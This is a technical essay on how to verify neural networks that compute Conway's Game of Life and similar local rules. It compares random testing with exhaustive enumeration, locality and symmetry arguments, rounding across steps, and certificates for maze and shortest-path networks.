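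Berkovich and Buehler's transformer, LifeGPT, takes the whole board as input, so testing all 512 neighbourhoods would not be enough to verify it. It generates the next board one cell at a time. A temperature setting controls how much randomness enters each choice, and at temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely option. Berkovich and Buehler ran the model at temperature 1 on 110 test boards with live-cell densities spread evenly from 0 to 1, and it got 109 entirely right. They attributed the one failure, on a board with about 95% of its cells alive, to the temperature, and argued that LifeGPT had effectively learned the rules of Life. A separate benchmark of ten boards, or 10,240 cells, supported this.

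Berkovich and Buehler then set the temperature to 0, started from the ten benchmark boards, and fed the model's output back in as its next input for 249 steps. Three of the ten games diverged from the correct result, two starting with a single wrong cell and the third with two. They concluded that LifeGPT approximates the Life algorithm extremely well but does not replicate it exactly. The failures tended to occur on mostly dead boards with small clusters of live cells near the edges. Filling cells independently at random almost never produces such a board, because the live cells scatter across the whole grid. The 110 test boards therefore left out a kind of board that ordinary play produces, even though they covered every density.

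A second version of LifeGPT, trained only on boards that were about half full, shows the effect of density more clearly. Its accuracy was above 99.5% on test boards with at least 40% of their cells alive, but fell below 80% on some boards with between 10% and 30% alive. A tester who used only half-full boards would have noticed at most a slight weakness.

Berkovich and Buehler also overstate how much of the domain their training boards cover. They give the number of possible 32-by-32 boards as 2³², about 4.3 billion, and describe 10,000 training boards as roughly 0.0002% of the total. But a board of 1,024 cells has 2¹⁰²⁴ possible states, about 10³⁰⁸, so the true fraction is negligible.

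*The Geometry of Logic* (Lopes, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports similar drops on less familiar boards. It compares a new design with an ordinary transformer on Life and other tasks, and counts a board as correct only if every cell is right. The new model scored 88.7% on the usual test boards and 79.3% on a shifted set that follows the same rule, while the ordinary transformer fell from 80.5% to 69.1%. The standard error of both shifted scores, over ten training runs, is about 13 percentage points, so this is weak evidence of a real drop on Life, and the LifeGPT result is clearer.

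### Testing with broken networks

Results on Life boards do not show how often random tests miss a fault, because nobody knows how many faulty networks passed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured this in November 2026 by breaking networks on purpose. They took four networks that they had already proved correct:

- an arithmetic-logic unit (ALU), which performs five operations on pairs of 8-bit numbers;
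- the day-of-week network;
- a routing network, which chooses an exit port for a data packet from its 32-bit address;
- a network that applies the Luhn checksum, a test for mistyped card numbers, to strings of 16 digits.

They made 200 mutants of each network, each a copy with one weight set to zero, raised or lowered by one, or reversed in sign. They then used exact methods to check whether each mutant was still correct on its entire domain, and 567 of the 800 were not. Finally, they checked how many of these incorrect mutants would have passed a test on 20,000 random inputs.

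| Network | Inputs in the domain | Broken mutants | Missed by the random test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALU | 327,680 | 186 | 0 |
| Day of week | about 292,000 | 172 | 1 |
| Routing | about 4.3 billion | 158 | 29 (18%) |
| Luhn checksum | 10¹⁶ | 51 | 12 (24%) |
| Total | | 567 | 42 (7.4%) |

The random test did very well on the ALU, although 20,000 draws cover at most about 6% of its domain, evidently because a broken weight there causes wrong outputs for many inputs. Random tests are more likely to miss faults that affect a smaller share of the domain. In the routing network that share can be tiny, because some units handle a single route that applies to a small part of the address space. If a route depends on the first 16 bits of the address, for example, it applies to one address in 65,536, and 20,000 random addresses miss it about 74% of the time.

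Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested the checksum with a larger sample of a different kind, an existing test set of 40,000 card numbers, but it did only slightly better. It missed 11 of the 51 broken mutants, compared with 12 for the smaller sample.

The overall miss rate of 7.4% understates how likely a mutant is to be broken once it has passed the random test. Of the 200 routing mutants, 42 were still correct and would pass any test, and another 29 were broken but passed the random test. So 41% of the 71 routing mutants that passed were broken. These proportions do not carry over to trained networks, because random changes to single weights are an artificial source of faults. They do show that 20,000 correct answers are not always enough to establish that a network is correct.

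### Dijkstra's argument

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the general case against relying on samples in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), long before these networks existed. His example was a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. There are 2⁵⁴ possible pairs, so testing them all is possible in principle, but at some tens of microseconds each it would take more than 10,000 years.

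Dijkstra argues that the circuit must be right for every pair of numbers, even though the machine will perform only a negligible fraction of those multiplications in its lifetime, because nobody knows in advance which ones it will perform. Programmers can write "the product" without knowing the numbers only if every product is correct. For the same reason, a Life network that fails only on a rare neighbourhood is hard to rely on. Anyone using it on a new board would first have to look for that neighbourhood, which takes about as much work as applying the rule directly.

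Dijkstra adds that a tester who treats the circuit as a black box can only do "testing by sampling". A sample covers almost none of the domain and can miss whole classes of critical cases. He therefore concludes that a tester can find bugs this way but can never prove that there are none.

He also explains why small error rates become serious in large systems. If a program has *N* components and each is correct with probability *p*, the whole program is correct with probability of about *pᴺ*. The same arithmetic applies to the cells of a board. Berkovich and Buehler report that LifeGPT reached at least 99.9% accuracy at every temperature after about 20 passes through its training data. If each cell had an independent 0.1% chance of error, only about 36% of 32-by-32 boards would be entirely correct.

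Dijkstra's conclusion about testing depends on the size of the domain. In another essay, *On the reliability of programs*, he accepts that one can check a black box by giving it every possible input, and rejects this for the multiplier only because it would take too long. He estimates 30,000 years at 2¹⁴ multiplications a second. At that speed, 512 multiplications, one for each Life neighbourhood, would take 1/32 of a second. A Life network needs more than one multiplication per neighbourhood, but the full check would still have been quick on 1970 hardware. For domains as large as the multiplier's, Dijkstra recommends studying the internal structure to argue that if certain cases work, all the others must too.

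### What a sample can measure

Sampling is the right tool for estimating how often a network errs on inputs drawn from a particular distribution. Its precision depends on the number of draws and hardly at all on the size of the domain. With 10,000 independent draws, a tester can estimate an error rate to within one percentage point at 95% confidence, whether the domain has 512 members or 2¹⁰²⁴. This estimate is usually what people need for a network that sorts photographs, since no one expects it to be perfect or can list all its possible inputs.

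A sample can also quickly reject a bad network. The hand-built network with one mistyped weight, which is wrong on 28 of the 512 neighbourhoods, would fail a test of 54 random draws about 95% of the time. Someone training hundreds of networks can discard most of them this way and run the full check on the rest.

The transformer of May 2025 could only be tested by sampling. Its author ran 10,000 random 100-step games and found no errors. The boards within a game depend on one another, so a cautious use of the rule of three counts each game as one draw. This gives 95% confidence that fewer than 3 in 10,000 such games contain an error. The result is strong, but it applies only to games whose starting boards are drawn in the same way.

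## When 512 checks settle every grid

If a network passes the checks on all 512 neighbourhoods, it handles every pattern of nine cells correctly. For many convolutional networks, passing also proves that they compute a correct step of Life from every state of a board of any size, even though a 16-by-16 board has 2²⁵⁶ possible states. This argument depends on the network's design, and it fails for the transformer of May 2025.

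### From one cell to the whole board

The argument depends on the network using the same weights at every position (weight sharing) and on its receptive field, the set of input cells that can affect one output, being no larger than the cell's neighbourhood. Under these conditions, the network's answer for any cell on any board is *f*(*p*), where *p* is the cell's nine-cell neighbourhood and *f* is the same function for every cell.

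If *f*(*p*) equals the Life rule *g*(*p*) for all 512 patterns, the network computes a correct step on a board of any size. Each cell's neighbourhood is one of the 512 patterns, so *f* and *g* agree on it and the network's answer for that cell is right. Since every cell is right, the whole board is right.

Gilpin designed his networks so that only the first layer has a three-by-three window. The later layers have one-by-one windows, which process the numbers at one position without bringing in any other cell. A second three-by-three layer would widen the receptive field to 25 cells, with about 33.5 million possible patterns. Such a network might still compute Life, but 512 checks would not prove it, because the 16 outer cells could change the output.

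Both properties have to be established by reading the network's code, because no number of runs on small boards could rule out a program that behaves differently on boards more than a thousand cells wide. After that, a single run is enough to check all 512 patterns. They fit as separate three-by-three blocks on a board of 48 by 96 cells, and the tester checks the answers at the centres of the blocks.

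### Edges, averages and positions

On a wrapped board, the window always holds one of the 512 patterns. On a board with edges, the window around an edge cell extends past the board, and the network fills the missing positions with padding. If everything beyond the edge counts as dead, the padding must be the number that represents a dead cell. Zero padding is correct when dead is 0 and alive is 1. Some networks use −1 and 1 instead, so zero padding introduces a third value that the check never covered. On a 16-by-16 board, this affects the 60 cells along the edge.

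The padding also has to match the specification. A network that pads with dead cells can pass all 512 checks and still make mistakes at the edges of a board that should wrap around. Bhattacharjee and colleagues state their result on Life for every wrapped board with sides of at least three cells. On a board two cells wide, a cell's left neighbour is also its right neighbour, so one cell appears twice in a window.

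Normalisation can invalidate the argument in a way that is harder to notice. Many networks rescale their internal numbers to keep them within a convenient range. The argument still holds if the scale is a fixed constant or is computed from the numbers at one position, but it fails if the scale is computed from an average over the whole board, because distant cells then affect every answer.

Suppose someone adds a layer to the hand-built network that computes *x* = 2*N* + *c* and outputs 1 when *x* is 5, 6 or 7. The new layer subtracts the board's average *x* and then adds 8.5. Each live cell adds 2 to the *x* of each of its eight neighbours and 1 to its own, so on a wrapped board with a share *d* of its cells alive, the average is 17*d*. On an exactly half-full board, the average is 8.5, so the layer changes nothing and every answer is right. On a board with 10% of its cells alive, the average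 is 1.7, so the layer raises every *x* by 6.8. A dead cell with no live neighbours then has *x* = 6.8 and wrongly comes alive. A tester who placed the 512 patterns only on half-full boards would miss this error.

Without weight sharing, a network for an *n*-by-*n* board has a separate function for each of the *n*² cells, and each function needs its own 512 checks. The result covers only that board size. Errors can also differ from cell to cell. Gilpin mentions earlier work on a chaotic cellular automaton in which training without weight sharing prevented full learning, because some regions of the grid behaved in more complex ways than others.

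### Repeated steps

The proof covers one step from a board of zeros and ones. To run more steps, a program feeds each output back in as the next input, but a raw output is often not exactly 0 or 1.

*Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning* (Bibin and Dereventsov, 2024) gives weights for a Life network with 23 parameters. The network uses tanh, a smooth function that maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. A dead cell with two live neighbours should stay at 0, but the network outputs 0.0834. It outputs 1.0621 for live cells that survive and 1.1482 for newly born cells. With a threshold of 0.5, the network is right on all 512 neighbourhoods.

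One of their designs for predicting several steps feeds this kind of network's output back in as its next input. With the published weights and no rounding between steps, the predictions go wrong almost at once. The simplest test is a block, a two-by-two square of live cells that never changes under the Life rule. The table gives the raw values calculated from the weights.

| Cells | Start | After one step | After two steps |
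|---|---|---|---|
| The four cells of the block | 1 | 1.062 | 0.221 |
| The eight cells along its sides | 0 | 0.083 | 0.593 |
| The four cells at its corners | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After two steps, the block is below the threshold and the cells along its sides are above it, so the live cells have died and eight dead ones have come alive. The 512 checks did not cover this case, because 1.062 and 0.083 are not in the input domain.

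The remedy is to apply the threshold after every step, so that the next step receives only zeros and ones. The proof then extends to any number of steps by induction. The starting board is correct by definition. If the board after *t* steps is correct, it consists of zeros and ones, so the one-step result applies and the board after *t* + 1 steps is also correct.

Explicit rounding is unnecessary if the raw outputs are already exactly 0 or 1, as they are in the four-generation Life network that Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked. Each output of that network depends on a nine-by-nine square of input cells, which has 2⁸¹ possible patterns, or about 2.4 × 10²⁴. Checking each of the network's four blocks on 512 neighbourhoods takes 2,048 checks, and these suffice because every block passes a board of exact 0s and 1s to the next.

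Fetrat Qharabagh, Back de Luca and colleagues (2026) also combine a shared local function with rounding in *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks*. A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, and a graph neural network updates each node using its own numbers and messages from its neighbours. They train small networks on the instructions for a single node, average them, and use the result at every node of a whole graph. In each round, a step function turns the outputs into zeros and ones before the nodes exchange messages. They note that without this rounding, approximation errors can compound over many rounds and invalidate the computation.

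The theorem assumes a limit on the number of neighbours per node, since otherwise the local function would have no fixed set of inputs. It also assumes infinitely wide networks and guarantees success only with high probability. It is therefore a result about training, and a particular finite network would still need its own check.

Rounding cannot correct a network that sometimes gets a single step wrong. Berkovich and Buehler's transformer generates each cell as a discrete symbol, so its inputs are always valid boards, but three of its ten long games still went wrong.

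### Why the argument fails for the transformer

The transformer of May 2025 has neither of the two properties. For each cell, attention first computes a score *a*ⱼ for every cell *j* on the board, and then turns the scores into weights with a formula called softmax:

*w*ⱼ = exp(*a*ⱼ) / (exp(*a*₁) + exp(*a*₂) + … + exp(*a*₂₅₆))

The exponential function is always positive, so every cell on the board gets some weight. Suppose the nine cells of the neighbourhood all score 10 points higher than the other 247, which have equal scores. Together, those 247 cells get 247 / (247 + 9*e*¹⁰) of the weight, or about 0.12%. If the difference is only 5 points, they get about 16%.

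The distant cells' share of the weight also grows with the board. With the same 10-point difference, they would receive 83% of the weight on a 1,000 by 1,000 board. Attention that is sharp enough on one board can therefore be far too diffuse on a larger one.

The learned position codes let the network's answer for a neighbourhood also depend on where that neighbourhood lies. Readers discussing *Transformer neural net learns to run Conway's Game of Life* suggested using relative positions, which describe only how far apart two cells are. On a wrapped board, this would restore weight sharing, but softmax would still spread some attention over the whole board.

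Testing one neighbourhood in this network requires choosing one of 256 positions for it and one of 2²⁴⁷ states for the other cells. Across all 512 neighbourhoods, these choices give 2²⁶⁴ answers, or 256 for each of the 2²⁵⁶ boards. Running each neighbourhood once tests it at only one position, with one arrangement of the other cells.

Gwern Branwen's proposal to check "every possible 3x3 Life" could mean checking every three-by-three neighbourhood, wherever it occurs on a larger board, or every three-by-three board, which is a complete input of nine cells. For a convolutional network with both properties, the two checks are equivalent, because the middle cell of a three-by-three board has the whole board as its neighbourhood.

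A transformer trained on three-by-three boards, with nine position codes, can run on all 512 of them, and if every output is right, the model is correct at that size. This doesn't show that a model for 16-by-16 boards is correct, because that model has different weights and 256 position codes. One commenter guessed that a model moved to a smaller grid would do better than chance but get the wrap-around wrong, because the distance at which the board repeats has changed.

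### Two repairs

One way to make the transformer checkable is a hard mask. Before the softmax, the program sets the score of every cell outside the neighbourhood to minus infinity. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so those cells get no weight and the nine remaining cells share all the weight. The other parts of a standard transformer process each cell's numbers separately, so with one attention layer the receptive field is the neighbourhood.

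Because the position codes remain, the tester has to check each neighbourhood at each position, for a total of 256 × 512 = 131,072 checks. Each run on a board gives 256 answers, so testing takes far fewer runs than checks. Passing every check proves the network correct on all 2²⁵⁶ boards of that size. This proof does not extend to other sizes unless someone also removes the position codes.

The author's variant with fixed attention gives distant cells no weight. If the position codes also have no effect in it, 512 checks are a complete proof, but if traces of the codes still reach the classifier, the proof needs all 131,072 checks.

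Applying a mask produces a different network, so the result does not carry over to the original. The original was interesting because it learned the neighbourhood's location during training, without having it specified in advance.

The other repair leaves the network as it is and proves that the distant cells can never change an answer. Let ε be the total weight on the 247 distant cells. Write *m*ᵢₙ for the weighted average of the nine nearby cells' lists of numbers and *m*ₒᵤₜ for that of the others. The result of attention is

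*m* = (1 − ε) *m*ᵢₙ + ε *m*ₒᵤₜ,

which differs from *m*ᵢₙ by ε(*m*ₒᵤₜ − *m*ᵢₙ). The masked network would compute exactly *m*ᵢₙ, because removing the distant cells leaves the proportions among the nine unchanged. Let *D* be the largest possible distance between two cells' lists, and suppose that the later layers magnify any change by at most a factor *K*. The distant cells can then shift the raw output by at most *K*ε*D*. If this is always smaller than the masked network's margin, the two networks give the same answers.

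The proof therefore still uses the 131,072 checks. The tester runs them on the masked network, records the smallest margin, and shows that *K*ε*D* stays below it on every possible board. With a single attention layer, ε and *D* also come from finite lists. Before attention, a cell's numbers depend only on its state and position, so there are 512 possible sets of numbers and 512 × 512 = 262,144 possible scores. To find the largest ε, the tester gives each distant cell the state with the higher score and each nearby cell the state with the lower score.

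Whether the proof succeeds depends heavily on the score difference. In an invented example, *D* is 2, *K* is 10 and the smallest margin is 0.1. With a score difference of 10, the shift is at most about 0.025 and the proof succeeds. With a difference of 5, the bound is about 3.1 and the proof fails. The network could still be correct in that case, because the bound assumes the worst at every stage.

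Testing on random games is a poor substitute for such a bound. On random half-full boards, about 124 of the 247 distant cells are alive, give or take 8, so their combined effect hardly varies from board to board. In the worst case, every distant cell is in whichever state does the most damage, and a random board almost never comes close to that.

### Hard attention and discrete states

Another option is to design the network from the start so that it can be enumerated. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, did this for graph algorithms such as breadth-first search, which explores a graph outwards from a starting node. They replaced softmax with hard attention, in which each node receives a message only from its highest-scoring neighbour. They also forced the numbers at each node and edge into a fixed, finite set of states.

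A node's next state then depends only on its current state and one message, and both come from short lists. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova could therefore compare every possible transition with the algorithm. Edge lengths can take any value, so they kept these separate from the states and used them only to break ties between equally ranked neighbours. The tie-breaking also needs only a finite check that, for every pair of states, being the best neighbour by length raises the attention score. They checked their trained networks in this way and concluded that each follows its algorithm on graphs of any size.

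All the models, discrete and conventional, were trained on graphs of at most 16 nodes. On breadth-first search over 1,600-node graphs, one conventional network was right on 98.5% of nodes but got no graph entirely right. The discrete network got every node of every graph right, at every size and on all six tasks. Without the discrete states, it did no better than the conventional networks.

The design has drawbacks. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained their networks on every intermediate step of the algorithm. When they trained on final answers alone, no network reached a perfect score, even on breadth-first search. Hard attention also cannot average over a node's neighbours in a single step, and Life requires counting neighbours. A Life version could use nine attention heads (separate attention computations run in parallel), each fixed on one cell of the neighbourhood.

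### Mazes and shortest paths

Bhattacharjee and colleagues apply the same reasoning to two tasks in which information has to travel across the whole input. One network computes how far each open cell of a maze is from a goal. It repeats one local update with the same weights at every cell and step. Each cell has a bit that records whether the search has reached it. An open cell's bit becomes 1 if the cell is the goal, or if its own bit or any of its four neighbours' bits is already 1.

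Seven bits describe a cell's local situation: whether it is a wall, whether it is the goal, and the search bits of the cell and its four neighbours. Of the 128 combinations, only 80 can occur (64 for open cells and 16 for walls), because a wall is never the goal and the search never reaches one. The network passed all 80 checks, including those showing that a wall's search bit stays at 0, so the excluded combinations cannot arise later.

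Induction over the steps then shows that a cell at distance *d* from the goal has a bit of 0 for the first *d* steps and 1 from then on. The network counts the steps with a 0, which gives *d*. The 80 checks and this argument form a certificate, a finite record of checks that proves a claim about a network. It covers mazes of every size and shape, provided the network runs for at least as many steps as the largest distance and at most about 1.39 million. The upper limit exists because the number format cannot hold larger sums exactly.

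A nearly correct local update offers no such guarantee. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained networks of the same design, but four times as wide, on example mazes. These networks got between 98.6% and 99.7% of cells right on 10-by-10 mazes, but at most 0.15% on 30-by-30 mazes.

The other network finds shortest paths from a source node in a graph whose edges have whole-number lengths from 1 to 5. Each node stores a closeness, which is 4,096 minus its distance from the source, or 0 if that would be negative. The source starts at 4,096 and all other nodes at 0. In each round, a node subtracts the length of the connecting edge from each neighbour's closeness and finds the largest result, *m*. It should then keep the larger of *m* and its own closeness, *c*.

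A node can have any number of neighbours, so it is impossible to list every neighbourhood. But the team established by examining the weights that the neighbours affect the update only through *m*. It was therefore enough to check that the network's formula, ReLU(*c*) + ReLU(*m* − *c*), gives the larger of *c* and *m* for every possible pair. The formula was correct for all of the about 16.8 million pairs.

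By induction, after *t* rounds each node's closeness reflects the shortest path of at most *t* edges. A shortest path never visits a node twice, so one round fewer than the number of nodes is enough. The network then outputs the true distance up to 4,096, and 4,096 for anything farther away.

The proof therefore predicts where the network first fails. On a chain of edges of length 5, the 819th node after the source is at distance 4,095, and the 820th is at 4,100, which is too far. On a chain of edges of length 1, the first error should come at node 4,097. The team logged both predictions before running the network, and the errors began at exactly those nodes. The network had earlier passed every test on graphs of up to 200 nodes, but those tests could not have revealed the limit because no distance in such a graph can exceed 199 × 5 = 995.

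## What full enumeration costs as the grid grows

Locality reduces a check to 512 neighbourhoods only when the network's design allows it. For a network that reads the whole board at once, like the transformer of May 2025, exhaustive enumeration means running every possible board. The time this takes is

number of inputs × time per run.

If an input has *D* cells and each cell has *M* possible states, there are *Mᴰ* possible inputs, a count Gilpin gives for cellular automata in general. A Life neighbourhood has 2⁹ = 512 possible inputs, and an *n*-by-*n* board has 2 to the power *n*².

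When the parts of an input have different numbers of possible values, the total number of inputs is the product of those numbers. The arithmetic-logic unit that Bhattacharjee and colleagues certified applies one of five operations to two 8-bit numbers, so it has 5 × 256 × 256 = 327,680 possible inputs. Checking them all took 4.5 seconds.

### Whole boards

The table gives the time for a full check at two speeds. The higher speed, a billion boards a second, is a round figure for a large installation. Jia and Rinard (2021) measured the lower speed, about 2.24 million runs a second, on a single processor core for a small aircraft collision-avoidance network (*Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*). About 450 such cores would reach the higher speed.

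| Board | Possible states | At a billion a second | At 2.24 million a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 | 512 | 0.5 microseconds | 0.2 milliseconds |
| 4 by 4 | 65,536 | 66 microseconds | 0.03 seconds |
| 5 by 5 | 33.6 million | 0.03 seconds | 15 seconds |
| 6 by 6 | 6.9 × 10¹⁰ | 69 seconds | 8.5 hours |
| 7 by 7 | 5.6 × 10¹⁴ | 6.5 days | 8 years |
| 8 by 8 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 585 years | 261,000 years |
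| 16 by 16 | 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ | 3.7 × 10⁶⁰ years | 1.6 × 10⁶³ years |

Real checks can be slower. The arithmetic-logic unit check took 4.5 seconds, or about 73,000 inputs a second, and at that rate the 6-by-6 boards would take eleven days. Each run also takes longer on a larger board, which the table doesn't include. Attention computes a weight for every pair of cells, so a transformer needs 81 weights on a 3-by-3 board and 4,096 on an 8-by-8 one. But that is only a 50-fold increase, while the number of boards grows by a factor of 3.6 × 10¹⁶.

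Each extra cell doubles the number of boards. Since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, a machine that is a thousand times faster can handle about ten more cells in the same time. That is a small gain, because going from *n*-by-*n* to the next size up adds 2*n* + 1 cells. Speeding up from a billion boards a second to a trillion would cut the 8-by-8 check to seven months, but the 9-by-9 check, with 17 more cells, would still take about 77,000 years. If computers doubled in speed every year, a 16-by-16 check would take as long in 192 years as an 8-by-8 check does now.

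In *Cultivating the Garden of Eden* (2023), Beer checked all 562,949,953,421,312 patterns of 7 by 7 cells for a different purpose. He was looking for patterns that can occur only at the start of a game because no earlier state leads to them, and he found none. The work took several years, but that time can't be compared directly with the table because each pattern required a search for a possible predecessor instead of one run of a network. At 8 by 8, he had finished only the patterns with at most 11 or at least 49 live cells, about 0.001% of the total.

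### Predicting several steps at once

A convolutional network that predicts several steps ahead can also have too many inputs to enumerate. Each step spreads a cell's influence one cell further in every direction, so predicting a cell's state after *k* steps requires a window of (2*k* + 1)² cells.

| Steps predicted | Window | Possible inputs | At a billion a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 by 3 | 2⁹ = 512 | 0.5 microseconds |
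| 2 | 5 by 5 | 2²⁵ ≈ 33.6 million | 0.03 seconds |
| 3 | 7 by 7 | 2⁴⁹ ≈ 5.6 × 10¹⁴ | 6.5 days |
| 4 | 9 by 9 | 2⁸¹ ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 77 million years |
| 5 | 11 by 11 | 2¹²¹ ≈ 2.7 × 10³⁶ | 8.4 × 10¹⁹ years |

Springer and Kenyon trained networks for one to five steps. Each network has one block per step, made up of a three-by-three layer followed by a one-by-one layer, so its receptive field is exactly the window in the table. None of the smallest networks learned two or more steps. Two-step networks succeeded more than half the time once they had at least four times the minimum number of filters, but networks for three or more steps did not reach that rate even with 24 times the minimum.

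The tests used random boards, but checking every board was feasible for two-step networks. At 2.24 million runs per second, a full check takes 15 seconds for one network and 16 minutes for all 64 copies of one design. A single three-step network would take eight years at that speed, and a full check of a four-step network is infeasible.

The two-step check needs extra inputs for the edges of the board, because cells beyond the edge are always dead in these experiments. In the interior, three live cells in a row can bring a neighboring cell to life in the first step, and that cell can then affect the second step. A cell beyond the edge stays dead instead, so the correct answer for an edge cell can differ from the answer for the same pattern in the interior. An edge cell's window contains 15 cells on the board and a corner cell's contains nine, so the four sides and four corners add 4 × 2¹⁵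 + 4 × 2⁹ = 133,120 inputs, an increase of 0.4%.

Checking the blocks one at a time would be far cheaper, but this works only if each block passes a valid board to the next. The weights that Springer and Kenyon set by hand have this property. In exact arithmetic, their block computes

ReLU(*s* − 10*r*), with *r* = ReLU(*N* + *c*/10 − 3) and *s* = ReLU(*N* + *c* − 2),

where *N* is the number of live neighbours and *c* the state of the centre. The result is 1 for a cell that should be alive and 0 for any other. 512 checks of this block therefore cover any number of identical copies in a row.

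There is no such assurance for a trained network, because training compares only the final board with the correct one. The numbers passed between blocks need not represent a board. A network could make every five-step prediction correctly without ever computing the board after one step. In that case, there is no intermediate answer to check against the Life rule, and the tester has to check all 2¹²¹ inputs.

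Bibin and Dereventsov tried two designs for predicting several steps. One feeds a single network's output back into it, and the other connects separate copies in sequence. Neither learned three steps or more, whatever the starting weights and training method, so every network that succeeded was small enough to enumerate. Even if the design that reuses one network passed on all 2²⁵ two-step windows, this would prove only that its two-step predictions are correct, because a third step would start from unrounded numbers.

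### Larger neighbourhoods and more states

Some cellular automata use larger neighbourhoods than Life does. Aach, Goebbert and Jitsev (2021), in *Generalization over different cellular automata rules learned by a deep feed-forward neural network*, trained networks on Life-like rules with neighbourhoods of 3 by 3, 5 by 5, 7 by 7 and 9 by 9 cells. The number of patterns grows from 2⁹ to 2⁸¹, as it does for multi-step predictions. (The paper excludes the centre cell and gives the smallest count as 2⁸ = 512, but 2⁸ is 256.) Their network also has to infer the rule from several consecutive boards, so its input space is even larger.

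The rules stay short as the neighbourhood grows because they depend only on the centre cell and the number of live neighbours. This gives 18 cases for a 3 by 3 neighbourhood, 50 for 5 by 5 and 162 for 9 by 9. But a network that takes the 81 cells of the 9 by 9 neighbourhood separately has 2.4 × 10²⁴ possible inputs.

Adding states per cell increases *M* instead of *D*. With three states, a neighbourhood of nine cells has 3⁹ = 19,683 patterns, which are still easy to enumerate. With the 256 grey levels of an ordinary black-and-white digital image, it has 256⁹ = 2⁷², or about 4.7 × 10²¹. Checking them all at a billion a second would take about 150,000 years. A Sudoku grid has 81 cells and nine possible digits for each, so there are 9⁸¹ ways to fill it, whether correctly or not. That is about 2 × 10⁷⁷, or 1.7 times the number of 16-by-16 Life boards. Bhattacharjee and colleagues certified their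 Sudoku checker on all of these grids in under a second by examining its weights instead of running it on each grid.

### Using symmetry

Under the Life rule, rotating a neighbourhood by a quarter turn or mirroring it does not change the centre cell's next state. Combining these moves gives eight operations, which are the four rotations (including the one that changes nothing), each with or without a reflection. Neighbourhoods that these operations turn into one another form a class, and a tester might hope to check only one member of each class.

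The number of classes is the average, over the eight operations, of how many patterns each operation leaves unchanged:

- Doing nothing leaves all 512 unchanged.
- A quarter turn, in either direction, leaves 8. The four corners must match, the four side cells must match, and the centre can be either state, which gives 2³.
- A half turn leaves 32, because the centre and four pairs of opposite cells can each be chosen freely.
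- Each of the four mirror operations leaves 64, because three cells lie on the axis and the other six form three pairs.

The sum is 512 + 8 + 8 + 32 + 4 × 64 = 816, and an eighth of this is 102. *X-Rule's Precursor is also Logically Universal* (Gómez Soto and Wuensche, 2016) lists these 102 classes, which have one, two, four or eight members each.

Grouping by centre state and neighbour count leaves only 18 cases for Life, but this doesn't work for every symmetric rule. The rule that Gómez Soto and Wuensche study gives the same result for rotated and mirrored patterns but distinguishes between arrangements with the same count, so describing it takes all 102 classes.

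Whole boards have more symmetry if they wrap around. Shifting every cell of a wrapped board by the same amount shifts the next board in the same way. There are *n*² shifts, and combining them with the eight rotations and reflections gives 8*n*² operations when *n* is at least 3, so a class has at most 8*n*² members. Ethier and Lee (2015) calculated the exact number of classes in *Counting toroidal binary arrays, II*.

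| Wrapped board | Classes | Reduction | Largest possible reduction (8*n*²) | Time at a billion a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 | 26 | 20-fold | 72-fold | 0.03 microseconds |
| 4 by 4 | 805 | 81-fold | 128-fold | 0.8 microseconds |
| 5 by 5 | 172,112 | 195-fold | 200-fold | 0.2 milliseconds |
| 6 by 6 | 239 million | 287-fold | 288-fold | 0.2 seconds |
| 7 by 7 | 1.4 × 10¹² | 392-fold | 392-fold | 24 minutes |
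| 8 by 8 | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ | 512-fold | 512-fold | 1.1 years |

On small boards, the reduction falls short of the maximum because many configurations are symmetric. The empty board, for example, is the only member of its equivalence class. On larger boards, symmetric configurations are too rare to matter.

Symmetry makes full enumeration feasible on 8-by-8 grids, but not on larger ones. The 9-by-9 boards fall into 3.7 × 10²¹ symmetry classes, which would take 118,000 years to enumerate. For 16 by 16, symmetry reduces the count by a factor of at most 2,048 (2¹¹), which leaves about 2²⁴⁵ boards.

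### When the symmetry argument is valid

Let *T* be one of these operations, *f* the network and *g* the rule. Suppose that the network is right on a board *b*, so that *f*(*b*) = *g*(*b*). The tester wants to conclude that it is also right on the transformed board *T*(*b*). This follows in three steps:

*f*(*T*(*b*)) = *T*(*f*(*b*)) = *T*(*g*(*b*)) = *g*(*T*(*b*)).

The last step uses the rule's symmetry, but the first uses the network's symmetry, which requires a separate proof. Beer could safely use rotations and reflections to shorten his search because he was studying the rule itself, not a network.

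The hand-built network with the mistyped weight for its top-left neighbour shows how the shortcut can fail. An obvious way to program the shortcut is to count from 0 to 511 and skip any neighbourhood that is a rotated or mirrored copy of an earlier one. The top-left cell is the first of the nine binary digits, so it is dead in the first 256 neighbourhoods, and the faulty weight has no effect on them. After that, the only new classes have all four corners alive. The network also gets these right, since they have at least four live neighbours, so it passes all 102 checks.

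Training on a symmetric rule doesn't guarantee symmetric weights. Bibin and Dereventsov say symmetric filters are hard to achieve with random training boards. They built a training board from four mirrored copies of the same pattern, so that the network saw each neighbourhood in several orientations. They also chose not to include all 512 neighbourhoods, partly because symmetric filters would make most of them redundant. That reasoning may be acceptable for choosing training data, but using it to justify a shorter check would be circular, because it assumes that training has produced symmetric filters.

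Image networks are only approximately symmetric. Bökman and Kahl (2023), in *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries*, studied networks trained to give the same answer for a photograph and its mirror image. One network was penalised during training whenever the two answers differed. Each filter in its first layer was either nearly symmetric or had a nearly exact mirrored twin. The match was looser in another network, which was trained with mirrored photographs but without the penalty. Neither result would justify skipping half the inputs, because a small difference between twin filters can change the answer on an input with a small margin.

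Bökman and Kahl also give an exact condition for a convolutional layer. Mirroring all its filters must have the same effect as reordering its input and output channels. In a Life network with a single three-by-three layer, this means every filter is either its own mirror image or the exact mirror image of another filter. The two filters in such a pair must also have equal offsets, and the later layers must treat them identically. To cover all eight rotations and reflections, the same must hold for every rotated and mirrored version of each filter. A program can confirm this by comparing the network's parameters.

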